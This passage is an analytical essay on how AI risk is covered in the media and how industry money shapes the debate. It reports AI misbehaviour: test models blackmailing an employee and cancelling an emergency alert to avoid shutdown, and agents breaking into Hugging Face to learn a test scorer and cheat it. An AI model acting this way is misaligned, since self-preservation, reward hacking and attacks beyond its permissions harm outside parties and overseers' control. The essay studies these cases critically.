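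Later in 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies, and Drew Spartz made a video about it for his YouTube channel, Species. The video did poorly at first. Spartz told the audience at an event for video makers, some of whom work with or are funded by AI safety groups, that he then replaced the word "blackmail" in the title with "murder". According to his account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the video later reached 10 million views. Social Discovery's *Species* lists it as "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown". The new title probably helped, since the video itself was the same, although YouTube might have started recommending it for other reasons.

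The "murder" comes from a second scenario in the study. The video describes an accident that traps the employee in a server room, where the heat rises and the oxygen falls. An emergency alert goes out, and the model can cancel it. According to the video, Claude Opus and GPT-4.1 let the man die more than half the time, and three other models did so more than 90% of the time. Spartz had a reason to say "murder", because a person who cancelled an alarm so that a colleague would suffocate would be guilty of it. But "literally" is wrong, because the employee and the server room were fictional.

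Spartz deserves credit for publishing his references with times and page numbers, which few newspapers do. The list is headed *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, apparently the video's old title. Readers can use the list to see where the script goes wrong. Two seconds in, the narrator says that an AI blackmailed an employee, and the reference is Fortune's article about the first test. Four seconds later he says that "NO ONE told it to do this" and that the researchers didn't even hint at it, but the reference is the appendix to the second study. A viewer would assume that both lines were about the same experiment. In both experiments, the testers gave the model a fairly large hint by writing emails that contained a secret and a threat. In the one Fortune covered, they also told it to think about its goals.

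At 39 seconds the narrator explains that all this was a "sting operation", so anyone who watches for a minute knows it was a test, but people who see only the title don't. The narrator also says that the "godfathers of AI" endorse the results. The list includes talks by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are often called that, but it dates both talks to 2024, before the experiments. It gives no source for an endorsement.

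The video's most interesting figures come almost ten minutes in. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee 6.5% of the time when it believed it was in a test, and 55% of the time when it believed the situation was real, though its beliefs can only be inferred from what it wrote. This difference is evidence against the idea that the model blackmails mainly because it recognises a test and plays the part of the evil computer. If it did, blackmail should be more common when it suspects a test. Telling the model not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. These figures make a better case for concern than the word "murder" in the video's title.

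Other people then made videos about this one. Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, in which a streamer plays the original, both exaggerates the danger and jokes about it. Its title describes the fictional employee as "someone" and the event as having "just" happened. The streamer announces that every major model "wants to continue to exist". He also complains that an AI that lets the man die only half the time "sucks", and compares the models' cheating with his own at school.

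### Three accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face. The Decoder reported early on that they had acted "on their own to steal solutions" for a cybersecurity test. That motive is easy to understand, but it turned out not to be the main one.

METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They already had a way to cheat, but their reasoning shows that they wrongly expected the scorer to fail them for using it. Finding solutions to particular tasks was a less common reason.

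The headline "AI agents hacked a company to hide their cheating" would be accurate, but most readers would assume that the agents were hiding it from people. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to get past a piece of software. That may not be reassuring, because an agent willing to attack an outside company over a test score could do a lot of damage without deceiving anybody.

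OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A warning shot is deliberately aimed to miss, so the phrase suggests that the break-in did little harm and that worse may follow. It also leaves out who was responsible. Newport blames OpenAI directly, calling its experiments "reckless" and its behaviour "negligent". He compares the company to someone who sends a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. California's lawsuit is closer to his view, since it alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

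| | Who acts in this account | The question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | The agents | Why did training produce agents that behave like this? |
| OpenAI | Nobody in particular | What will more capable systems do? |
| Newport | The company | Why did OpenAI let it happen? |

All three accounts could be true. The agents could have been targeting the scorer, OpenAI could have been careless, and a worse incident could follow. But readers who see only one account will probably blame different things and support different remedies, depending on which one they see.

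METR's account is also incomplete, because its agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how far the intruders got. An article based only on that investigation would be mostly about scheming agents and hardly at all about the people who ran the experiment, but only because of the agreement's terms, not because METR had found that those people did nothing wrong. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites an older argument by Johnson and Verdicchio, much like Newport's objection, that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for the autonomy of the humans who cause the harm.

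Some evidence suggests that the story is not only about one careless company. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents left their test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. This suggests a common problem with agents of this kind, but it could also mean that all the companies are careless, as Newport would probably say.

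### Words and pictures

It is hard to write about these systems without verbs meant for people, but some of those verbs mislead more than others. "The model threatened to reveal the affair" describes an email, which anyone can read. "It threatened him to avoid being replaced" adds a motive. There may be evidence for that motive, such as a mention of the replacement in the model's written reasoning. "It was afraid of being replaced" adds a feeling, and nothing in the tests shows that the model had one. Fox Business made the system sound brave instead by writing that it is "not afraid of blackmailing its engineers".

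Avoiding verbs like "threatened" altogether can also mislead people. "The program produced some text" is accurate, but it makes a threat sound harmless even when the program has an email account and can send the threat.

Some of this language comes from researchers. In October 2025 the Guardian reported on researchers who thought AI models might be developing a "survival drive". Slashdot's *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say* (2025) quotes a former OpenAI employee using the same phrase. His reason was instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on is useful for many different goals, whether or not a model minds being switched off. But "drive" also means an urge, like hunger, and people who read only the headline will probably take it that way.

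In 2021, Anthis and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work with AI. In 2023 they interviewed 27, including 13 from the first round. They found that professionals also argue about whether an AI system is an ordinary software tool or something more like a human colleague. A reporter who asks two experts how to describe a chatbot may therefore get incompatible answers.

In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how human AI sounds in what people write and say about its use in health. They took sentences that mention an AI system, hid its name, and used a language model to estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. For example, "she" is more likely than "it" before "comforted me all night". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a human pronoun to that of a non-human one, so zero means both are equally likely and a positive score means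 the sentence describes the system as a person. Scores varied more on TikTok and Reddit than in news articles and press releases. The scores don't show whether an author believes the machine has a mind.

Pictures, especially of armed machines, can frame AI danger just as verbs can. Robinson and Bridgewater put Hamilton's anecdote under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", after the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The picture's caption was a question about whether a drone could "turn on its creators". The web address of The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* still describes the drone as going "full Terminator".

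A picture of a weapon suits a story about a military drone, but a robot with a gun above an article about chatbots or engineered viruses illustrates the wrong danger. An AI system that escaped control might do its damage through computer networks, and a terrorist who gets advice from an AI model doesn't need a robot. Readers who think "AI catastrophe" means androids with rifles may find the idea ridiculous, or may relax because they haven't seen any androids. This is only a plausible guess. Zhou and colleagues transcribed the audio of the videos they studied and ignored the pictures, and Anthis and colleagues used only text, so neither study can show how common such images are or how they affect people.

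### Counting the coverage

The three cases are famous because they were dramatic, so they are a poor guide to ordinary coverage. Zhou and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 62,783 English-language items from December 2022 to December 2024 that mentioned both health and language models. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove irrelevant items, which left 21,773: 2,254 news articles from US outlets, 634 research press releases, 3,559 YouTube videos, 3,272 TikTok videos and 12,054 Reddit posts.

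They scored the tone of each item by its vocabulary, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). The tone was generally positive and became more so over the two years. YouTube and TikTok were the most positive, and news was the most negative, averaging about neutral. People on the two video platforms also used more words like "definitely" and fewer like "maybe". So Spartz's certainty is typical of online video, but his alarm isn't, at least on this subject.

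GPT-4o-mini also flagged mentions of risk. Most of the items it flagged were about the quality of information, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice. Few explained how a language model works, and posts on TikTok and Reddit were the least likely to mention risks. These results are less accurate than those for tone. The model scored 0.74 for risk against human judgements of 100 items, on a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

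On every channel, reports about one person or event were more common than reports about the wider situation. News had the highest share of wider coverage, at only 31.5% of articles. A blackmail test or a rogue drone is easy to report as a single event. The general problem behind it, that systems sometimes pursue a score in ways their makers didn't intend, is much harder to turn into news because it has no date or victim.

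The sample is limited to health, one of the most hopeful subjects in AI, and articles about weapons would surely be gloomier. Anthis and colleagues studied a broader sample of 371,312 articles from English-language newspapers around the world and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. The articles run from 2018 to mid-2024 and the tweets to April 2023. They used a program to find groups of words that tend to appear together, then read the most typical texts in each group. The three main arguments they found were about whether to slow AI down or speed it up, whether AI is a tool or a mind, and whether its abilities come from deliberate design or emerge as engineers make systems larger.

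Fast and Horvitz studied thirty years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside growing hope for its use in medicine. Fear and enthusiasm can evidently increase together, so asking whether "the media" has become more negative about AI makes little sense without saying which use of it.

Studies also seem to disagree about which dangers get the most coverage. One that Zhou and colleagues cite found that news around the world concentrates on social and legal risks and risks to people's rights. The research on British headlines that Hoes and Gilardi cite found that alarming coverage often had existential themes. These findings can both be right if most articles about risk deal with everyday problems and the most frightening ones deal with extinction. The Inquirer reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on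 AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships. This suggests that extinction had not been dominating the news for years. All these findings predate September 2026, when warnings from Anthropic's employees were widespread, and coverage may have changed a lot since.

Zhou and colleagues measured tone and subject matter but not whom reporters quote, and Anthis and colleagues looked for themes. Counting sources would be valuable because a story can depend on very few people, as the drone story did on a single colonel.

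### Two sides and equal space

False balance means giving two sides equal coverage when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favors one. Climate change is the usual example. For years, reporters often paired a scientist who thought humans were warming the planet with someone who denied it, which gave audiences the impression that experts were evenly split.

People disagree about where most experts stand on AI risk. The Inquirer writes that "most AI experts in academia and industry" see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species, but gives no source for this. Most respondents in Field's survey thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two statements don't contradict each other, since a catastrophe can be worth worrying about without being imminent or killing everyone. But an editor who relied on only one of them would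 treat either the worried researchers or the sceptics as a fringe, so both sides could complain of the same treatment. Field's sample isn't representative enough to settle where most experts stand.

Public appearances also can't establish how opinion on existential risk is divided. Koçak and colleagues found a fairly even balance of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, but that mainly reflects whom Fridman invited and what he asked them.

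Even with a reliable headcount, an editor wouldn't know how much space to give each side. If one engineer in ten thinks a bridge is about to collapse, a report that gives that engineer a tenth of the space isn't much use to drivers. They need to know what the engineer has seen and why the other nine aren't worried. But a five-minute studio debate between one person from each side won't leave time to explain that nine out of ten engineers would drive across.

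## The case that industry spreads doubt about AI risk

A studio debate can make a settled question look open, and companies have exploited that before. When studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies tried to make the public think that scientists were still arguing, which gave governments a reason to wait even without proof that cigarettes were safe. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." Oil companies later did much the same with climate change.

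In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether AI companies might spread doubt about superintelligence. The institute summarises his paper in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. Baum distinguishes scepticism that aims at the truth from scepticism with another aim, such as avoiding regulation. He found only hints of this second, political kind about superintelligence. Some AI researchers seemed to be playing the subject down to protect their field, which had lost funding in the 1970s after its grand predictions failed. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, but he thought they would work very well if companies tried them.

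One reason is that many of the experts on superintelligence are the people who might build it. It is as if the scientists who bred tobacco plants had also been the leading authorities on lung cancer. Another is that many independent researchers are sincerely sceptical, so a company could quote them without paying anyone. The uncertainty is also very hard to remove, since nobody can safely build a dangerous superintelligence to see what happens. (Baum's remedies, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also summarises, include warning people about misleading claims before they hear them.)

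AI companies have similar incentives to tobacco companies, since they sell a profitable product and regulation could cost them a lot. But the scientific evidence is different. Tobacco companies denied what large studies of smokers had already found, whereas nobody has studied a superintelligence, so a person who doubts the danger isn't denying a finding. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had no AI products to protect, and weeks of argument barely changed their minds.

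AI companies have also behaved differently from ExxonMobil, whose scientists accepted that fossil fuels were warming the planet while its publicity campaigns cast doubt on it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Jacob Coxon claims that AI executives use milder words with the press than in private, which would be a little closer to what ExxonMobil did but would not amount to denying the risk.

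Baum foresaw that companies might express concern to look responsible, as polluters advertise that they care about nature. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because if doubt and alarm both count as evidence of manipulation, nothing a company says can count against it. It is better to look at claims that people can check.

### What opponents said about SB 1047

Anyone can check a claim about a bill against its text. California's SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Fortune (2024) reports that the state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024 and that a fierce lobbying campaign followed.

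The best-known claim came from Y Combinator, a company that funds startups. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes a letter in which Y Combinator said that software developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their products. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, called this "categorically false".

It was based on a real clause, which *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) explains required developers to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill's safety standards. But perjury requires a lie. A company that tested its model properly and truthfully certified that it had done so would not have committed perjury if a terrorist then used the model in a way nobody had thought of. Executives could have gone to jail if they had certified tests that they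 knew had never taken place.

The opponents did have a defence. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that Chris Lengerich, a startup founder, thought nobody could do what the bill required. Before training a model, developers had to state under penalty of perjury whether it might reasonably have hazardous capabilities. California law also treats an unqualified statement of something you don't know to be true as equivalent to a statement you know is false, so a cautious lawyer might have worried about signing. But the bill required reasonable assurance rather than certainty, which an executive could honestly swear to.

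Y Combinator's letter disclosed the perjury clause in the same sentence as the jail claim, after arguing that people who misuse AI should bear the responsibility for it (Geek News Central, 2024). The false part of the claim was the word "simply". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also opposed the bill, described the clause more accurately when it wrote that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new regulator could go to jail for perjury.

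Other claims by opponents came from the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a16z's campaign website and a group of Democrats in Congress.

| Claim | Who made it | What the bill said in summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" | Y Combinator | Developers must certify their compliance under penalty of perjury |
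| Developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse | R Street's coalition | Developers must give reasonable assurance against certain catastrophes |
| Developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that didn't exist yet | Democrats in Congress | Developers must consider such guidance |
| The bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" | a16z | Nothing that could prove or disprove a forecast |

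The first three claims are false or exaggerated, but the bill's defenders exaggerated a point too. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters to the Democrats, correctly says that the bill didn't require anyone to follow the guidance. It also says that the guidance had come out in July 2024, but only a draft came out that month.

It is harder to say whether any of the opponents knew that their claims were false. Y Combinator could afford legal advice on perjury, but people who hate a bill often sincerely believe the worst reading of it. Anyone who repeated the jail claim after Wiener publicly answered it on 1 July had less excuse. The reply to him from a16z (2024), on 2 August, opened by calling his aims laudable and forecasting that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the US.

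False claims can also spread through people who believe them. Lovely's *Lies and deception* describes how Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress when she opposed the bill. By Lovely's account, Li and the members had made false claims about it. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members in its letter. Each may have trusted the sources they cited, but to a reader it would have looked as if a growing number of independent judges agreed.

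Some objections did not depend on false claims. The House Science Committee Democrats wrote that the tests and standards the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped", a judgment many safety researchers would accept. In August Wiener removed the perjury clause. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it covered models based on their size rather than their use, so there is little sign that the jail claim led to the veto.

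Y Combinator and a16z signed their letters, so none of this was astroturfing. The people who first made the jail claim did so openly. The claim was false, but nobody has produced evidence that they knew that.

### Leading the Future and its money

When Baum wrote in 2018, no one was spending much money on the subject. That changed in August 2025 with the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Fortune (2025) reported that it would start with $100 million, support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it thought were holding back AI.

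*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites election filings showing that the network has received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, a16z and a16z's founders. By early November 2026, the network had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, a super PAC aimed at Republican voters.

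Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by AI super PACs and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. One would expect them to discuss it if this money were paying for doubt about AI risk. Think Big told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The rival network, Public First, which favours stricter regulation and has money from Anthropic, also praised Trump to some audiences and criticised him to others. Each advertisement names the super PAC that paid for it, but voters would have had to look up the filings to learn that the same donors funded both Think Big and American Mission.

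The money seems intended to influence politicians rather than public opinion about AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted to regulate the industry and reward those who didn't. The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. He lost in June. Other legislators could conclude that regulating AI may hurt their careers, even if their views on whether AI is dangerous don't change.

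It is hard to say how well this worked. Both networks spent heavily on the race, so the result doesn't show the effect of either one alone, and Bores thinks the money drew more attention to AI as a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. Sledge's sources think the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Bot Mutiny adds that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

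### Paid to worry about China

Leading the Future also has a sister organisation, Build American AI, that does talk about AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* describes it as a nonprofit offshoot that would spend at least $10 million on advertising and doesn't have to name its donors. The heads of Leading the Future promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

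In spring 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 was recruiting social media influencers for Build American AI. It invited Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers, and she wrote about the campaign for WIRED. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) reprints parts of her article. The offers included $5,000 for a TikTok video, and an SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". In a sample script that began "I just learned" and ended "I'm Team USA!!!", the speaker said that if China won the AI race, it could get their family's personal data and take American jobs.

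Lorenz found two posts by influencers who write about motherhood and family life. One of them told 412,000 followers that it was important to invest in American AI. Both labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't say that a group tied to an AI industry super PAC had paid for them. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, calls these "undisclosed influencer ads", though only the sponsor was undisclosed.

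The missing name matters because of the campaign's intended audience. According to its briefing document, the campaign had been using "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators and now wanted left-leaning political commentators too. Many of their followers would probably have discounted the message if they had known it came from technology investors. The hired schoolteacher in the earlier example misled viewers in much the same way.

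The campaign's claims are hard to call false. China is trying to catch up with the US in AI, and what it "could" do after winning is a forecast. The campaign also doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. It warns of a different danger, for which the remedy is to build AI faster. A viewer could accept every claim and still think that AI might escape human control. The campaign is better evidence that industry money promotes a competing fear than that it spreads doubt.

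The practice isn't unique to AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Tom Steyer's campaign in California paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each, and that a network of influencers in Kentucky promoted a Republican candidate for the Senate without any of them acknowledging payment. Some AI safety groups also pay video makers.

Build American AI also says it has hundreds of thousands of "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help "beat China" by leaving their contact details. That is a little over a dollar for each of its first 500,000 names. The supporters appear to be mostly real people, which makes this milder than classic astroturfing, but clicking on an advertisement is weak evidence of commitment. Some advertisements said "Congress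 must act now", so someone who wanted strict regulation could easily have signed up by mistake.

The most deceptive episode involved two accounts on X that appeared to belong to opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", posed as someone terrified of AI. Obsolete, a newsletter by Lovely, recounts how Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, connected both to Build American AI. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's home, John Doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". People associated with the super PAC blamed that sort of language for the attack.

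In June Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Some of John Doomer's posts, such as a boast about mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres, are so strange that the writer may have meant them as parody. But parody depends on readers recognising it, and the account didn't say who was running it. Whoever wrote the posts knew that John Doomer wasn't a frightened member of the public, but the admission doesn't establish whether anyone at Build American AI knew.

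### A reporter called Michael Chen

In April 2026 a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Chen worked for a news site called The Wire by Acutus and wanted comments on an AI bill in Tennessee. He had already written the headline, his questions were loaded, and he would accept only written answers. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, had heard from him in February, according to its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

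Calvin sent the email to Johnston, who could find no such reporter. Johnston reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Model Republic, 24 April) that the site had published 94 articles in under four months, with no named editors or reporters. The AI detector Pangram classed 69% of the articles as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly AI-written.

Detectors make mistakes, but the site's own code supported the result. That code, which every visitor's browser downloaded, included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site also exposed its editing records to anyone who typed in the right address. Typically, the first and last corrections were 44 seconds apart, and the site published the article about ten seconds later. The software had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and the site published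 them anyway.

At least one expert was fooled. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, answered the site's questions about hiring and then wrote on LinkedIn that Acutus was the work of "a number of independent journalists".

All this is strong evidence that software wrote most of the site, and good evidence that Michael Chen was software too. Johnston's account of who was behind it is a longer chain of inference:

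1. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, who runs a Republican public relations firm called Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. The articles often suited Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes. Johnston inferred that Novus ran the site.
2. Novus lists a consulting firm called Targeted Victory as a client, and the head of Targeted Victory, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.
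3. About 15% of the articles were about AI, and they tended to make the same arguments as Leading the Future. Johnston inferred that the super PAC might be using the site, and he introduced this conclusion with the words "If I'm right".

Even if every link is real, the super PAC may not have paid for any of the articles. Targeted Victory has other clients, and about 80 of the 94 articles were about subjects other than AI, such as drug prices, cryptocurrency and Senate races, so if Acutus was working for clients, it probably had several. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* calls the evidence "circumstantial" and "not a smoking gun", although its headline states the link to OpenAI without qualification.

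According to Obsolete, Leading the Future replied that it hadn't known about Acutus, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The reply confirms that someone working for the super PAC had used the site, which Johnston had not been able to show. It doesn't confirm that the super PAC's money paid for the articles. The super PAC would have good reason to deny knowing about the site whether or not it had ordered them.

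Acutus falsely described its work as "independent reporting" by experts from many industries, and whoever built the software must have known this was false. The site also hid its owner. Johnston didn't check every article for errors, but even an article that quotes someone accurately can be part of a deceptive operation. One article attacked John Sherman, a safety campaigner, for saying on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI.

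Others who retold the story often dropped Johnston's "if". PauseAI wrote that the "trail of ownership" appeared to lead back to OpenAI, whereas Johnston had written about funding from a super PAC. On 4 May the Tech Oversight Project said that research had "exposed" Leading the Future as being behind the site. In August, Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* described the site as "backed by massive companies, Super PACs and PR firms", but also said that Leading the Future and OpenAI might be telling the truth when they distanced themselves from it.

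By then Acutus was still online but hadn't published anything since Johnston's article. Plagiarism Today calls it "a dismal failure" that attracted almost no readers, so it can't have changed public opinion about AI much. Other political groups with more money have tried the same thing. News From The States reports that a group called One Nation runs at least six imitation local news sites in states with important Senate races, and that small type at the bottom of the Alaskan site names One Nation as its owner.

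### "OpenAI's super PAC"

Model Republic's headline said that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding Acutus, and Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* used nearly the same phrase. The phrase makes it sound as if OpenAI owns or pays for Leading the Future, which the company denies. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) says that the company has never given money to a super PAC and doesn't direct Leading the Future, and that the Brockmans donated to it "in a personal capacity". It also says that groups campaigning on AI should not use "tactics like astroturfing".

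Gizmodo reports from election records that Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. Their $25 million is a fifth of the $125 million that Koltai found, and most of the rest came from a16z and its founders, so "a16z's super PAC" would be a better nickname. (The firm is also an investor in OpenAI.)

Palantir, which sells data software to governments, also denies funding the groups. Joe Lonsdale, one of its co-founders, backs the super PAC. QuitGPT's campaign page *Bleeding the Future* correctly names Lonsdale and Brockman as individuals, but its opening lines say that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC. Campaign Legal Center, a more careful organisation, makes a similar mistake in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which lists OpenAI itself among the donors who gave more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry.

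OpenAI's employees have also given money to the other side. Inc. (2026) reports that people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and another candidate. If donations by individuals made a group "OpenAI's", the company would be backing both sides. But the company's president is not an ordinary employee, and $25 million is more than a hundred times what these donors gave.

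There are also better reasons to connect the company with the super PAC. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised on setting it up, though OpenAI says he has no current involvement. According to Obsolete, Brockman told WIRED his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission, and a policy strategist in Washington said congressional staff routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If legislators treat the super PAC as the company's voice, OpenAI can benefit from the super PAC's threats while disowning its methods.

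The strongest evidence against OpenAI's account comes from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. On 3 May he told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. OpenAI's statement could be literally true even if the Brockmans' money reached Build American AI through Leading the Future, which had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025.

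Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, as the headlines did. Or he may have been describing an arrangement that OpenAI doesn't want to admit. Build American AI could help settle the matter by publishing its list of donors, but the law doesn't require it to.

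## The case that the alarm is manufactured

Some people make the opposite accusation, that rich donors have paid for the public's fear of AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the US, and blamed the gap on "propaganda money". In September 2026, when others were calling the warnings a "psyop" or a "hoax", CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quoted Sacks as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic."

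Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years tracing the money behind AI safety groups. She argues that much of it comes from a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy); Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype; and the cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. She calls the movement they fund "top down" rather than grassroots.

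Weiss-Blatt also thinks the media spread the panic instead of investigating it. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she reviews a documentary that presents Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, as standing between the doomers and the accelerationists. She points out that the Future of Life Institute had given Harris's organisation $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk. Viewers who took Harris for a neutral guide would have wanted to know about this grant.

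The best version of this argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. Suppose a senator hears from a think tank, a professor, a former engineer and a popular science channel that AI could kill everyone, and counts this as four independent opinions. If the same donor pays all four, and chose them because they already agreed, the senator should count them as one. People who disagree may be more numerous, but nobody has paid to bring their views to the senator.

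Sacks, Weiss-Blatt and their allies make three claims that need different evidence: that donors pay for the warnings about AI risk, that the warnings help Anthropic by bringing in regulation, and that they drive people to violence.

### A few donors and hundreds of groups

In *2023*, her review of that year for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt put the movement's spending on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars since 2014, excluding work on subjects such as fairness and privacy. A year later her figure had grown to $1.6 billion, shared among hundreds of organisations. About $780 million came from Open Philanthropy, and $665 million came from a single gift of cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute sold.

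Those two sums make up about 90% of the total, so she is right that the money comes from very few sources. But the total is a poor measure of spending on publicity. An organisation that has received $665 million may not have spent it, and two of the three Open Philanthropy programmes she adds together are named for global catastrophic risks in general. Open Philanthropy also pays for technical research, such as work on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

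It is also unclear how much the donors direct the groups they fund. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. The groups on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language, but that may be because the people in them read the same books. Donors who already fear AI will tend to give to people who agree with them, in which case the money helps spread a belief that it did not create.

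Sacks's polling is weaker evidence. China and the US differ in many ways that could affect the answers, including how freely people can criticise a technology their government promotes. A better test would compare the US with other rich democracies where these donors have spent little. If the donors had created Americans' distrust, Americans would probably share the donors' worries. Yet the Seismic Foundation found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, and Adelstein says most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss.

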